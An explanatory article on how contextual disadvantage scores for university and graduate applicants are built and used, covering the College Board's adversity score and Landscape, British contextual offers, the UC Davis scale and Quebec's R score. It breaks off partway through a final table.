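# Contextual disadvantage scores in selecting applicants: how they are built, whether they are valid, and what happens when they are automated

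## What is a contextual disadvantage score, and why do selectors use one?

A contextual disadvantage score is a number or category that summarises the circumstances behind an applicant's record, such as family income, school, neighbourhood and the help the applicant had. Selectors use it to interpret the record (grades, test scores and other achievements) in light of those circumstances. Most of the practice and debate comes from university admissions in the United States and the United Kingdom, though some large employers now treat graduates' records in the same way.

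Megan and Oliver are invented applicants for an economics degree at a selective English university. Both expect AAB in their A-levels, the exams that pupils in England sit at 18, and the course normally requires AAA. Megan attends a further education college in a seaside town, where the typical economics student leaves with a C. Her maths teacher left in November, and the college didn't find a replacement until March. She works two evenings a week, neither of her parents went to university, and nobody else has read her application. Oliver attends an independent school where AAB is slightly below average. He has classes of nine, a tutor on Saturdays and a careers adviser who has reviewed four drafts of his application.

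To learn more about Megan, a selector would ask how her grades compare with those of others at her college, how much teaching she missed and how much of her week she spent on paid work. The selector should ask the same about Oliver, because he could be at the school on a full bursary and living with a parent on benefits.

Selectors may ask for two quite different reasons. They may think that an applicant who earned AAB with little help is likely to get a better degree than one who earned AAB with a lot of it. Or they may think Megan deserves credit for what she overcame, however she does later. Degree results can test the prediction, but they provide little evidence about whether she deserves credit, and people who argue about these scores often switch between the two claims.

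### The score and its neighbours

A score combines indicators, each measuring one circumstance. Individual indicators describe the applicant, for example eligibility for free school meals or time spent in foster care. School indicators, such as average exam results, describe everyone at the applicant's school, and area indicators, such as a deprivation ranking, describe everyone in the neighbourhood. *Contextual Admissions* (2026), a guide by Universities UK, the national admissions service UCAS and the social mobility charity the Sutton Trust, rates individual indicators as highly reliable and school data as moderately reliable, and treats area data as useful background. It warns universities against relying on school or area data alone. For example, school data would make Oliver look privileged because he attends an independent school, even though he is on a bursary. Free school meals data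 would also miss him, because they do not cover independent schools. UCAS now gives universities a separate bursary indicator for such applicants.

A contextual disadvantage score differs from three similar tools. A contextual flag records only whether Megan meets the university's criteria, whereas a score can show degrees of disadvantage. A quota reserves places for a group, but a score does not, so the university could still reject Megan even if she had the highest disadvantage score in the pool. A scholarship means test uses family income to decide who receives money and doesn't affect how selectors interpret exam grades.

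Special consideration for illness or bereavement is harder to separate from contextual disadvantage. Universities UK tells universities to count only structural disadvantage and leave out personal extenuating circumstances. It also warns against counting the same thing twice, so a pupil who had exam adjustments should not get a lower offer for the same reason. Yet its list of indicators includes family estrangement and caring for a relative, which are as personal as bereavement. The distinction in practice seems to be between conditions that affect years of schooling and an event that disrupts one exam season.

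The effect of a score also depends on how applicants are selected. In holistic review, common in American colleges, readers weigh the whole application without a fixed formula, and the score is one piece of information among many. Under a fixed rule, common in Britain, meeting the criteria changes the entry requirement. Readers can take account of a parent's death or a term without a teacher, but two readers may weigh the same circumstance differently. A fixed rule is less sensitive to individual circumstances, but it is cheaper to run and easier to publish.

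### The gap in attainment

A contextual disadvantage score matters mainly on oversubscribed courses, where there aren't places for everyone who meets the requirements, because grades follow applicants' circumstances so closely. In 2025, according to Universities UK, 49% of A-level results at independent schools were A or above, against 23% at academies (state schools that run independently of local councils) and 15% at further education colleges. The pattern appears two years earlier, at GCSE, the exams taken at 16. In 2024/25, 25.8% of disadvantaged pupils reached grade 5, a good pass, in both English and maths, compared with 53.1% of other pupils. In October, Kenney (2026) reported in *9 things we learned from 2026 key stage 4 data* that the GCSE gap had then narrowed by the largest amount since before the pandemic.

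The A-level percentages count results, and many independent schools choose their pupils, so the difference between 49% and 23% does not measure what the schools themselves add. Whatever its size, a gap could also mean that poorer pupils have learned less by 18 and so start their degrees behind, or that their grades understate what they could do with the same teaching as everyone else. Both can be true of the same student. Universities UK believes that structural barriers lower grades in ways that hide potential. The gaps are a good reason to investigate this claim, but only students' later performance can test it.

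### From "Strivers" to the "adversity score"

The first prominent attempt to put a number on context came from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American non-profit that produced the SAT college entrance test under contract to the test's sponsor, the College Board. *Selecting the Strivers* (Carnevale and Haghighat, 1998) set out preliminary results, and the project reached the newspapers a year later. *ETS Creating Demographic Index for SAT* (Hoff, 1999) reported that ETS was working on two versions of an index, one that counted race and one that ignored it. The index would compare a student's SAT score with the average for students of similar background, and label as "Strivers" those who beat that average by 200 points or more. The project was timed in response to bans on racial preferences in admissions in several states, and to the fear of Anthony Carnevale, who led it, that the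 Supreme Court would ban them nationally.

The reaction was hostile. A lawyer for white applicants who were suing the University of Michigan called the version that included race "race norming dressed up in new clothes". Manzo (1999), in *SAT Officials at Odds On 'Strivers' Research Project*, reports that Gaston Caperton, the College Board's new president, found the idea "a little insulting" because he thought it excused low expectations, and that he promised to try to block any product. FairTest, a group critical of standardised tests, took the research as an admission that the same SAT score means different things for different people. ETS backed away, saying there was no product. Twenty years later, Carnevale told Gewertz (2019), in *Counselors Blast College Board's Plan to Assign Students a 'Disadvantage' Score*, that colleges "freaked out" and the College Board shut the programme down.

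The idea reached Britain through a government review of fair admissions led by Steven Schwartz, the head of Brunel University. His committee, the Admissions to Higher Education Steering Group, published *Fair admissions to higher education* in September 2004. It said that equal grades need not mean equal potential, and recommended "holistic assessment", meaning that selectors consider an applicant's context and skills as well as exam results. It wanted this at first only for borderline applicants and oversubscribed courses, because nobody had the staff or the data to do it for everyone. In the committee's first consultation, 86% of respondents agreed that universities should consider the obstacles an applicant had faced, but support fell to 65% when the question was about educational context.

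The committee thought that finding talent exams had missed was a legitimate aim of admissions, but that compensating for social disadvantage was not. It also thought it wrong to favour anyone automatically because of their background or school. Charles Clarke, the education secretary, endorsed the committee's principles "wholeheartedly" in a statement to Parliament (Hansard, 2004).

British practice has since moved away from that last condition. The University of Edinburgh adopted a formal policy in 2004, other selective universities followed, and UCAS began to supply standard data on applicants' schools and postcodes. The main practice to spread was the contextual offer, a place on lower grades than the standard requirement, commonly by one or two grades. A published rule that lowers the requirement for everyone who meets set criteria is automatic in the way the Schwartz committee disliked,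 and Universities UK now recommends automatic consideration for refugees, carers and estranged students. Workload probably explains much of the change, since a rule is far easier to apply to tens of thousands of forms than individual judgement. Not every university makes such offers, and many still have a skewed intake. The Social Mobility Commission, a public body, found that 29% of English universities admit more well-off young people than expected, according to Times Higher Education's *Top universities ‘under-enrol disadvantaged students’* (2026).

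The College Board, which had abandoned Strivers, returned to the idea in 2015 at the request of colleges. Its Environmental Context Dashboard gave admissions officers a single figure from 1 to 100 for the disadvantage in an applicant's school and neighbourhood. About 50 institutions tried it with little public attention. In May 2019 the Wall Street Journal described the figure as an "adversity score", and news spread that 150 colleges would use it that autumn. School counsellors spent the week on the phone with parents.

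David Coleman, the College Board's chief executive, defended the adversity score by saying that most students work with far less than the top third have, so an SAT score alone could mislead. Richard Kahlenberg, an admissions researcher who had advised the College Board on the design, made the fullest case in The Atlantic's *An Imperfect SAT Adversity Score Is Better Than Just Ignoring Adversity*. He argued that a student who scores 1200 after attending high-poverty schools and living in a high-crime neighbourhood has more long-run potential than one who scores 1200 with private schooling and paid tutors. He thought that readers give the SAT too much weight because it looks precise, and that a second number would help correct this. He had also wanted the score to include family circumstances, which it left out, but he preferred a rough measure to none.

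Kahlenberg offered no evidence on college grades for his point about potential, which drew the most serious objection. The John Locke Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that the SAT predicts college performance about as well for disadvantaged students as for others. It added that, in the College Board's own data, students with high adversity scores earned slightly lower college grades than their test results would suggest. If that is right, the 1200 comparison fails as a forecast, though it could still hold as a claim about what the student deserves.

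Other critics objected to how the score worked. In ACT's *Adversity Score* (2019), Marten Roorda, head of the rival testing company ACT, called it a black box because the College Board had not published the method and showed the result to colleges but not to students. Counsellors asked who would notice a mistake. This was a fair complaint, and the College Board later conceded much of it. Roorda also predicted that families would cheat by borrowing an address in a poor area or understating their income. A borrowed address might well have worked, but understating income would not have. A College Board official had told Kahlenberg that the score left out a student's own finances so as not to complicate "need-blind" admissions, in which colleges decide without regard to ability to pay.

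A 2005 study of 13 selective colleges by William Bowen and colleagues compared applicants with the same academic profile. Being a recruited athlete raised the chance of admission by 30 percentage points and being the child of a graduate raised it by 20, but coming from a low-income family did not raise it. Kahlenberg cited these findings, a good answer to Roorda's view that admissions officers could already judge hardship well without a score.

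The most lasting objection was that a neighbourhood's disadvantage may not match an individual applicant's. Jones-Mollod (2019), in *What an ‘Adversity Score’ Misses*, argued that the score would hurt students with just as much grit who lived somewhere better. Michael Bastedo, the University of Michigan researcher whose work informed part of the dashboard, replied that selectors would still have to learn about a disability or a parent's death from the rest of the application, and that the tool was meant to improve only one part of their reading. Some on the right saw the score as a covert form of racial quota, while an equity researcher writing in The Conversation thought it an inadequate remedy for a test that had been unfair from the start.

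Colleges in the pilot were mostly calmer. The University of South Carolina said it had admitted about 125 students a year, in entering classes of about 6,000, whom it probably would not otherwise have considered. At Yale, the share of new students on Pell Grants, the federal grants for low-income students, rose from about 16% before the dashboard to more than 20%, according to KPBS's *College Board Says It Is Replacing SAT 'Adversity Score'* (2019). That share had already risen from 12% a few years earlier, so the dashboard cannot account for all of the growth. A summary from Georgetown University noted that some other pilot colleges doubted the score had made any difference.

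In August 2019 the College Board dropped its single score. "The idea of a single score was wrong," Coleman said, because people took it for a measure of the individual student. The replacement, Landscape, had one scale for the school and another for the neighbourhood, according to Times Higher Education's *US admissions service backtracks from student adversity score* (2019), and the College Board promised to show students the data. Very little changed for selectors. Young (2019) pointed out in *College Board Ditches ‘Adversity Score’ and Revamps Effort to Give Context* that colleges could work out the old total themselves, and an official at Trinity University in Texas told him that it would use the new version exactly as it had used the old one. The College Board withdrew Landscape in 2025.

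### Where a score enters the decision

A score can come in at several points between a first contact and a final place, and Megan's application could meet it at any of these:

- Outreach. The university picks her for a summer school because of where she lives and studies. Having attended can then count as an indicator in its own right.
- Shortlisting. A flag on her form earns it a second reading, where AAB against a requirement of AAA might otherwise have ended the matter.
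- Interview. She gets a guaranteed or prioritised interview, on courses that hold them.
- Offer. The university asks her for AAB in place of AAA, or attaches a foundation year or a preparatory course to the place.
- Confirmation. She holds an offer of AAA, gets AAB in August, and the university takes her anyway.

Universities UK also says selectors should keep considering context where they can in Clearing, when universities fill their remaining places after results come out. It does not want applicants to get the same allowance twice, so if Megan already had a reduced offer, the university should not reduce it again in August. It also prefers universities to tell applicants early about any allowance. A lower offer in winter gives Megan a grade to aim for and a better basis for choosing between universities. A concession at confirmation helps only applicants who risked accepting an offer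 they might miss, not those who saw AAA on the website and never applied.

Employers have copied the method. In September 2015, Deloitte (2015) announced that it would use contextual data to fill 1,500 graduate and school-leaver posts in Britain, with a system from the recruitment company Rare. According to BBC News' *Firm 'hides' university when recruits apply*, an algorithm weighs signs of disadvantage, such as an under-performing school or a deprived area, alongside academic results. Deloitte said it would now regard a candidate with three Bs as exceptional if the average pupil at their school gets three Ds. Rare modelled the system on how leading British universities make offers, and built it using the exam results of more than 4,000 schools and colleges and a database of 2.5 million postcodes.

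Employers use contextual scores for much the same reason as in admissions. *Graduate recruiters 'filter out' poorer and minority applicants* (Times Higher Education, 2025) describes a University College London study of 17 large employers, which found that graduates from poorer backgrounds were 32% less likely to receive a job offer than those from wealthier ones. Even so, *How to use contextual recruitment to boost social mobility* (Kellman, 2026) reports that only 33% of employers in a small recent survey used contextual tools. Kellman, who works for Rare, recommends using the data to widen the pool of interviewees and to choose between borderline candidates. She also reports that candidates identified as socially mobile by Rare's system received offers at about the average rate in 2024–25. That is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much the system contributed without the rate at the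 same firms before they bought it.

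## How is a score calculated from data about privilege and support?

Anyone building a contextual disadvantage score has to decide which circumstances to measure, how much each should count, whom to compare the applicant with and how to treat blank answers. They must also decide whether to combine lack of help, such as having no tutor or careers adviser, with lack of money in the same score. Landscape is the easiest score to examine because the College Board published the method step by step before withdrawing the tool.

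### The Landscape formula

According to the College Board's *Landscape Comprehensive Data and Methodology* (2024), the calculation began with each applicant's high school and address, which colleges supplied. The address identified the applicant's census tract, a small area that the US Census Bureau uses for its statistics. Half of all tracts have between 2,900 and 5,500 residents. Applicants from the same tract got identical neighbourhood figures, even if their circumstances at home differed.

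Each tract had six indicators:

- College attendance: the predicted probability that a student from the tract enrols at a four-year college. It was a prediction because nobody had actual enrolment rates for every tract in the country.
- Household structure: the numbers of couples, single parents and children in poverty.
- Median family income.
- Housing stability: vacant homes, renting and turnover of residents.
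- Education level: how far the tract's adults had got in their schooling.
- Crime: the risk of being a victim, relative to the country as a whole.

Income came directly from a Census Bureau survey. The College Board calculated college attendance from the later enrolment of its own test takers. The crime figure was estimated by a model that used seven years of reports from more than 18,000 police agencies and about 100 socioeconomic variables, so it was partly a measure of poverty.

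The College Board used a statistical method called factor analysis to reduce 14 pieces of data to the other three indicators. Four concerned poor families: children in poverty, families in poverty, households on food stamps, and poor families headed by a single mother. The rest covered single parenthood, renting, vacant homes, rent as a share of income, adults without a degree, adults without a high school diploma, jobs in farming or mining, jobs outside the professions, unemployment, and crime.

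Many of these rise and fall together. Tracts with a lot of child poverty also tend to have a lot of households on food stamps, for example. Factor analysis treats the overlap as a sign of something unmeasured, a factor, that lies behind both. With a single factor F, and every item on a standard scale, the model for an item x is

x = λF + e

where λ, the loading, is how strongly the item moves with the factor, and e is whatever is peculiar to that item. If child poverty has a loading of 0.9 and food stamps a loading of 0.8, the model implies a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 between them. The software looks for the loadings that come closest to reproducing all the real correlations at once. A tract's score on the factor is then a weighted sum of its items, in which the items with high loadings generally count most. With three factors the arithmetic is longer but the idea is the same.

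People name the factors by interpreting them. The College Board found three factors and called them household structure, housing stability and education level. The weights come entirely from the overlaps between items, and the procedure does not test how much each item harms a child's schooling. Factor analysis would therefore give a low weight to a circumstance that did great damage but had little connection with the other items.

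The College Board then ranked all the tracts on each indicator and converted the ranks to percentiles from 1 to 100. A housing figure of 64 meant that conditions were harder than in 64% of American neighbourhoods. Ranking puts dollars, crime rates and factor scores on one scale, but it discards the size of the differences between tracts. In the middle of the range, where many tracts have similar incomes, a small difference in income can move a tract several places, while among the richest tracts a difference of tens of thousands of dollars may barely change a tract's rank.

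### Averaging and ranking again

Suppose a hypothetical tract has percentiles of 70 for college attendance, 64 for household structure, 58 for income, 81 for housing, 66 for education and 45 for crime. These add up to 384, and Landscape gave each indicator the same weight, so the average is 384 ÷ 6 = 64. A builder who thought housing mattered twice as much as any other indicator would count the 81 twice and get (384 + 81) ÷ 7 = 66.4. A builder who gave crime double weight instead would get (384 + 45) ÷ 7 = 61.3, about five points lower for the same tract.

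The College Board ranked averages such as this 64 and converted them to percentiles a second time before showing them to colleges. Few tracts are at the extreme on all six indicators, so the averages bunch towards the middle of the scale, and the second conversion spread them out again.

How far this second step moves a tract depends on how strongly the indicators are correlated. An average of 64 would stay at 64 if they were perfectly correlated, but would rise to the high 80s if they were uncorrelated, because the averages would cluster tightly. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, a plausible middle case, it would rise to the low 70s. At that correlation, the two reweighted versions would come out in the mid 70s and the high 60s, so the second ranking also widens the gap between them, from five points to seven or eight.

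Despite the equal weights, some circumstances counted more than once. Crime made up a sixth of the average on its own and was also one of the 14 items behind the three factors. Poverty entered through four of those items and again through median income. Because the College Board's document does not list the loadings, an outsider could follow the steps but could not work out how much any one circumstance counted in the final score.

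The high school average used the same six indicators, calculated from the tracts where the school's college-bound seniors lived. The College Board counted seniors as college-bound if they had taken one of its tests. Selectors could also see facts about the school itself, such as the share of pupils on free lunches or how many took Advanced Placement exams (tests of college-level work), but these did not enter the calculation. Using home tracts makes sense for a school on a poor street that draws its pupils from comfortable suburbs. But the average left out pupils who never took a College Board test, and if they were mostly the poorer ones, the school would have looked better off than it was.

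The earlier Environmental Context Dashboard also averaged the school and neighbourhood measures into a single score, the "Overall Adversity Index", according to *Admitting Students in Context* (Bastedo, Bell and colleagues, 2022). An applicant with 70 for the neighbourhood and 40 for the school would score 55, as would an applicant with 40 for the neighbourhood and 70 for the school. The College Board dropped the index in 2019, so the Landscape formula ends with the separate school and neighbourhood averages.

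Both tools also compared the applicant's SAT score with scores at the same school, but left this comparison out of the disadvantage figures. Bastedo and colleagues define the score in context as the applicant's score minus the school's 75th percentile, so a 1200 at a school where the top quarter starts at 1050 becomes +150. They chose the 75th percentile because the universities in their research were selective.

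### Counting criteria and adding points

Durham University counts criteria instead of averaging percentiles. Boliver and Jones (2025), in *Evaluating Contextual Offer Making at Durham University*, list six, of which an applicant must meet at least two:

- a home in an area where few young people go on to higher education (the lowest two fifths on POLAR, the official classification)
- a home in an area of high disadvantage (categories 4 and 5 of ACORN, a commercial classification of neighbourhoods)
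- attendance at a state school
- free school meals
- time in care
- estrangement from family.

An applicant can check this rule in a few minutes without software. It looks unweighted, but some criteria count for more than others in practice. About 93% of pupils in England go to state schools, according to *An analysis of school-based contextual indicators for possible use in widening participation*, so nearly everyone already meets one criterion and needs only one more. If Megan went to a state secondary school before her college, a home in the right postcode is enough. Oliver, at an independent school, can't meet the criteria for state schooling or free school meals. Unless he has been in care or is estranged from his family, he must meet both postcode criteria with a single address. The rule also gives no partial credit. A POLAR area in the second-lowest fifth counts in full and one in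 the middle fifth doesn't count at all, however close together they are.

Cardiff University combines criteria with points. Cardiff University's *Contextual admissions* page first sets out who qualifies automatically: people who have been in care, parents, carers, refugees and asylum seekers, people estranged from both parents, anyone eligible for free school meals during secondary school, and those who have completed certain outreach programmes. Other applicants depend on a score from 0 to 330, and those with 100 or more count as contextual. The points come from six sources:

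- average household earnings in the home postcode
- the POLAR classification of the area
- the deprivation index for the applicant's part of the UK
- sixth-form results at the applicant's school
- the share of pupils on free school meals at the school
- whether the applicant's parents have a higher education qualification.

The page does not list how many points each of these carries, so Megan could not work out her score even if she knew every fact about herself. Universities UK tells English universities to publish which indicators they use, how they weight them and why they are valid measures of structural disadvantage. That guide does not cover Cardiff, which is in Wales, but the advice is good and would be easy to follow.

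Cardiff prefers a weighted scale to yes-or-no criteria because advantages on some measures can then offset a disadvantage on another. Since the scale starts at zero, an advantage such as a prosperous postcode presumably adds few or no points rather than cancelling points from the school. Applicants in the automatic categories are exempt from this offsetting, so the points matter only for applicants outside them. For those applicants, five of the six sources describe a postcode or a school, which are the less reliable kinds of data, and only parental education describes the family.

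The Sutton Trust's *Evidence review on university contextual admissions* counted the indicators in the public policies of 55 British universities.

| Indicator | Universities using it, out of 55 |
|---|---|
| Time in care | 49 |
| Taking part in an outreach programme | 40 |
| POLAR (young people's participation in higher education, by area) | 35 |
| Free school meals | 35 |
| Index of Multiple Deprivation (area) | 31 |
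| Refugee status | 26 |
| Young carer | 24 |
| Estrangement from family | 23 |
| School-level measures | 19 |
| ACORN (area) | 7 |
| TUNDRA (like POLAR, but built from linked school records) | 7 |
| Child of a member of the armed forces | 7 |
| Ethnicity | 2 |

The median university used seven indicators, and most used between five and eight. Sixteen universities required applicants to meet several criteria, as Durham does, which can exclude many applicants who meet only one. The Sutton Trust thinks universities share an idea of what disadvantage is but differ widely in how they measure it, so the same applicant may qualify at one university but not at another. It sees weighted scores as a way to depend less on any one proxy and to recognise cumulative disadvantage, but worries that they are opaque unless universities explain the weights.

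These policies use POLAR as often as free school meals, even though England's regulator, the Office for Students, has said that POLAR should not be a high-stakes test of individuals. This is probably because every applicant has a postcode and UCAS supplies the POLAR data, whereas few universities can see what an applicant's parents earn. The Sutton Trust regards parental income as a better measure than free school meals, because some eligible families never apply for the meals. It notes that the government seems to be moving towards using household income for school funding, and universities might one day be able to use the same measure.

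Universities also disagree about which personal circumstances to count. UWE Bristol's *Contextual offers* page lists health conditions, learning differences and disabilities among the factors the university considers, alongside a composite measure from UCAS. Cardiff leaves disability out of its decisions because disability is a legally protected characteristic.

### A scale made from the applicant's own answers

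American medical schools know much more about their applicants' families because the shared application form asks directly about money. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, medical school turned eight of the form's answers into a scale of socioeconomic disadvantage. Edwin Garcia, writing for the university, names Joshua Fenton, Anthony Jerant and Peter Franks as the developers. The school has since trademarked the scale as the UC Davis Scale, according to UC Davis' *Medical school awarded grant to share best practices on socially accountable admissions reform* (2024).

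Henderson, Jerant and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationships among Self-Designated Disadvantage, Socioeconomic Disadvantage, and Academic Performance in Medical School*, give the fullest account of how it works. The percentages below show how common each circumstance was among 14,919 applicants in 2011–13. They come from a UC Davis slide that appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026). The eight answers are:

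- a waiver of the application fee (11.7% had one)
- a childhood in an underserved area (14.1%)
- a family that received public assistance (18.2%)
- family income, in four bands: under $25,000, $25,000 to $49,999, $50,000 to $74,999, and $75,000 or more (15.7% were below $50,000)
- whether the applicant contributed to the family's income (9.4%)
- any need-based scholarship for college (23.9%)
- the share of college costs that the family paid
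- the parents' highest level of education, in four bands from no high school diploma to a college degree (6.4% had parents who stopped at high school).

The weights again come from factor analysis, this time with one factor. Henderson and colleagues report that all eight answers had loadings above 0.25 but do not list them, so the exact weights are not in the paper. A loading of 0.25 is weak, since an item at that level shares only about 6% of its variation (0.25 squared) with the factor. The average loading must have been a good deal higher, because the main factor had an eigenvalue, a measure of how much variation it accounts for, of 2.60 out of a possible 8, or about a third. The next factor had an eigenvalue of only 0.17. This is a reasonable case for using one score instead of two or three, though one score does not capture most of the variation in the answers.

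The researchers rescaled the result to run from 0 to 100 and counted anyone who scored 20 or more as disadvantaged. They chose 20 by comparing the scale with a separate question on the form, which asks applicants whether they consider themselves disadvantaged. Of those who said yes, 93.8% scored 20 or more, and of those who said no, 83.8% scored below 20. This test is slightly odd, because the researchers built the scale partly to improve on that yes-or-no question. The exact cut-off made little difference, because most people scored either under 15 or over 50.

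The scale separates poor families from comfortable ones but barely separates comfortable families from rich ones. Household incomes of $80,000 and $800,000 fall into the same band, and any parent with a degree is in the top band for education. Doctors' children score zero, according to Fox News' *‘Race-blind America’ advocate Kenny Xu celebrates SCOTUS striking down affirmative action*, relaying a New York Times report. Many schoolteachers' children would also score zero on the published bands. The scale measures disadvantage and would need more bands at the top to measure privilege.

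All the answers except the fee waiver are self-reported. Each circumstance on the slide was more common among applicants from racial groups underrepresented in medicine, and the U.S. Department of Justice cites this to argue that the scale is a proxy for race. UC Davis (2026) "strongly disagrees" that its admissions are discriminatory.

### Work, care and help

Paid work counts on the Davis scale only when it supports the family. If Megan keeps the wages from her two evenings of work a week, she gets no credit, although she loses as much study time as a student who gets credit because she gives hers to her family. The Davis researchers may have thought that need matters more than hours, or they may have just used the question that was on the form. Durham and Cardiff do not count paid work at all.

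How much caring duties count depends on who builds the score. They qualify an applicant automatically at Cardiff, and fewer than half of the universities in the Sutton Trust's count use them as one indicator among several. Neither the Davis scale nor Durham's six criteria include them. Factor analysis would be a poor way to decide how much weight to give them. Students care for sick parents in families at every income level, so a question about caring would probably have a low loading on a factor made up mostly of money questions. It would then add little to the score, even for a student who missed half a school year to care for a parent.

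None of these four designs has an item for tutoring or help with the application. Oliver's Saturday tutor and the four reviewed drafts may well have done more for his application than his postcode did, but they would not change his score. Longer lists also omit this kind of help. The checklist in *A Call to Improve Conditions for Conducting Holistic Review in Graduate Medical Education Recruitment* lists a dozen hardships for applicants to tick, including a family on public assistance, parents who did not attend college, a first language other than English and a school where few pupils graduate, but it has no item for who helped them.

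The checklist does include one kind of help, attendance at a publicly funded enrichment programme, but it counts this as a sign of disadvantage. British universities treat outreach programmes the same way, and 40 of the 55 in the Sutton Trust's count used them as a criterion. Universities UK reasons that these applicants have already been assessed as coming from an underrepresented background and have done structured preparation for a degree. Both points are fair, but counting attendance this way means that a student who got a place on a summer school can score as more disadvantaged than a classmate who applied and was turned away. Universities UK partly addresses this problem by suggesting that universities accept programmes run by other organisations as well as their own.

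### Comparison groups and blank answers

Landscape let colleges choose between national and state percentiles. A tract with an average income for the country can be poor for a rich state, so the same applicant might look average on national percentiles and disadvantaged on state ones. State percentiles would suit a public university that recruits mostly from its own state, while national percentiles would suit a college that recruits across the country.

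The Dashboard had used a different comparison group, College Board test takers nationwide. Test takers probably live in better-off places than Americans in general. If so, the same street would have looked more disadvantaged on the Dashboard than on Landscape. Cardiff has a similar problem because it uses four separate deprivation indexes, one for each part of the UK, and the poorest fifth of Wales need not be as poor as the poorest fifth of England.

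The Davis scale uses fixed dollar bands instead of ranking incomes, which creates other problems. A family can live far better on $75,000 in a farming county than in San Francisco. The bands were already in use for 2011 applicants, and unless someone updates them, inflation alone will lift families into the top band.

How missing data are handled can affect a score more than the weights do. Suppose the housing figure of 81 is missing for the invented tract. Averaging the other five indicators gives 60.6. Filling the gap with a middle value of 50 gives 58.8. Treating the missing figure as the most advantaged value, 1, gives 50.7. This last method lowers the tract's average by more than 13 points, whereas doubling the weight of any single indicator changed it by less than three.

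Henderson and colleagues chose the strictest of these methods and coded every missing answer as the most advantaged category. This prevents rich applicants from gaining by leaving the income question blank, but it penalizes applicants who don't know what their parents earn, probably including some who have lost touch with them. Cardiff is strict about timing. It calculates the score from the original application and ignores anything that arrives later, so applicants who skip the question about parental education can't get the points by answering it afterwards.

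Often the gap is in the official data, and the applicant can't fix it. According to its *contextualised admissions* page, UCAS supplies one measure of GCSE results for English schools and another for schools in Wales and Northern Ireland, so a university that wants one scale has to convert between them. Most private schools are missing from the detailed English pupil records because they don't have to complete the annual census. The College Board withheld any school figure based on fewer than ten test takers. This is sensible, since one unusual pupil could swing the result, but it leaves selectors with less information about very small schools, many of which are rural.

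### Counting support separately

Most builders of these scores either count a lack of support as one more hardship or leave it out and assume that family income is an adequate proxy. Income is a fair proxy for private tutoring, which costs money, but a much weaker one for whether a school can find a maths teacher.

Suppose a score's builder measured hardship and lack of support separately, each from 0 to 100, with higher figures meaning more disadvantage. Oliver, who is on a full bursary and whose parent is on benefits, might get 80 for hardship and 10 for lack of support. The daughter of two accountants, at a rural school that has had no physics teacher for two years, might get 10 for hardship and 80 for lack of support. Both average 45, so a single averaged score would wrongly present them as equally and mildly disadvantaged.

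A selector who wants to predict Oliver's degree result should probably look first at his support, since good teaching may have raised his grades above what he would have achieved elsewhere. A selector who wants to credit him for what he has overcome should look at his hardship. Adding support and hardship together serves neither purpose well. A more ambitious way to separate them is to use statistical models that try to estimate the effect of each circumstance on an applicant's record.

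A separate measure of support would need data that hardly anyone collects. A school can confirm that an applicant received free school meals, but nobody keeps records of private tutoring, and applicants who have a tutor have a reason not to report it. Schools do know their class sizes and how many weeks they went without a maths teacher, so anyone who wanted to include support in a score could start by asking schools for those figures.

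## How should a score change an applicant's standing?

Suppose two applicants, A and B, are competing for the last place at an American college. A has an SAT score of 1400 and a disadvantage percentile of 80, meaning a harder background than 80% of the comparison group. B has 1450 and a percentile of 20. If the college adds one SAT point for every percentile of disadvantage, A wins 1480 to 1470. If it adds half a point, B wins 1460 to 1440. The two tie at five sixths of a point per percentile, because A is 50 SAT points behind B but 60 percentiles higher on disadvantage.

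A and B have the same records and backgrounds in both versions. The college has to choose the rate, and it can't find the right one by building the score more carefully. The right rate depends on what the adjustment is for. A college might adjust to predict better who will do well or to make the competition fairer, and these aims can lead to very different bonuses.

### The adjustment rules

The loosest rule is to show selectors the score and let them decide how much it matters, as the College Board did with its dashboard. Joy St. John, the director of admissions at Wellesley College, told Gewertz that it helped to know when an applicant lived in a remote rural community in Oklahoma, because a reader could then see what that applicant might bring to the campus. That would be hard to capture in a formula, but applicants can't find out how much weight the reader gave the score.

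A bonus fixes the rate in advance. A lower entry requirement is a bonus given in a single step, which can be large. According to Boliver and Jones, Durham University at first gave reductions, of up to three grades, only to students who had completed a summer school or its own access scheme. In 2018 every department began lowering its entry requirement by one grade for applicants who met the contextual criteria. The reduction grew to two grades in 2019 for those who made Durham their firm choice, and since 2020 the two-grade reduction has applied regardless of that choice.

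If A and B's college required 1450, or 1400 from anyone above the 75th percentile of disadvantage, both would qualify, but an applicant with 1440 at the 74th percentile would not. The rule also doesn't rank A against B, so a college with one place left would need another way to choose between them.

Reweighting changes how much each part of the record counts for every applicant, without using background. If disadvantaged applicants tend to have better school grades than test scores, a college can help them by giving grades more weight. This will also help a rich applicant with excellent grades and hurt a poor one who tests well.

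Reserved places let disadvantaged applicants compete only with each other, so their value depends on who is eligible. South Korea's leading universities have a "regional balance" track intended to broaden the geographic mix of their students. But *A Mechanism-Based Planning Framework for Equitable and Merit-Preserving University Admissions* (Lee, 2025) reports that the share of the track's entrants from schools in the Seoul metropolitan area rose from 51.6% in 2020 to 61.5% in 2024.

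Selectors can also compare applicants with their schoolmates. If the top quarter starts at 1150 at A's school and 1380 at B's, A is 250 points above that threshold and B only 70. This gives A credit for doing well where few others do, but it would disadvantage Oliver, the bursary student at an independent school, whose schoolmates are richer than he is.

The Strivers index compared each applicant's score with the score expected from their background, which the Educational Testing Service planned to predict from 14 categories (Salon, 1999). A Striver had to beat that prediction by 200 points and score between 1000 and 1190 out of 1600 (Education Week, 1999). These rules excluded both A and B, as well as anyone with an expected score of 1000 or more, who would have needed at least 1200 to beat the prediction by 200 points. The researchers may have reasoned that selective colleges would seriously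 consider anyone with 1200 anyway.

### Quebec's R score

Quebec's universities adjust marks in what looks like the opposite direction, by giving students credit for strong classmates. Most of their applicants come from CEGEPs, the colleges between secondary school and university. Each college sets and marks its own courses, so 88% in one class may reflect weaker work than 78% in another. *La cote de rendement au collégial* (2020), an official guide from the universities' joint office, the Bureau de coopération interuniversitaire, explains how the universities adjust for these differences.

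For each course, they first calculate a z-score, which is the student's mark minus the class average, divided by the standard deviation (the typical distance of marks from that average). They then correct it for the quality of the class:

R = ((z × D) + F + 5) × 5

F, the strength of the class, is the average of its members' z-scores in government-examined subjects at secondary school. D is the spread of those results. The two fives only remove negative numbers and stretch the scale. Most R scores fall between 15 and 35.

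The guide uses three made-up classes to show the effect. The weak class has F = 0.55 and D = 0.80, the strong class has F = 1.12 and D = 0.60, and the mixed class has F = 0.72 and D = 1.00. The second-best student has the same z-score in all three classes.

| Student | Class | Mark | z-score | R score |
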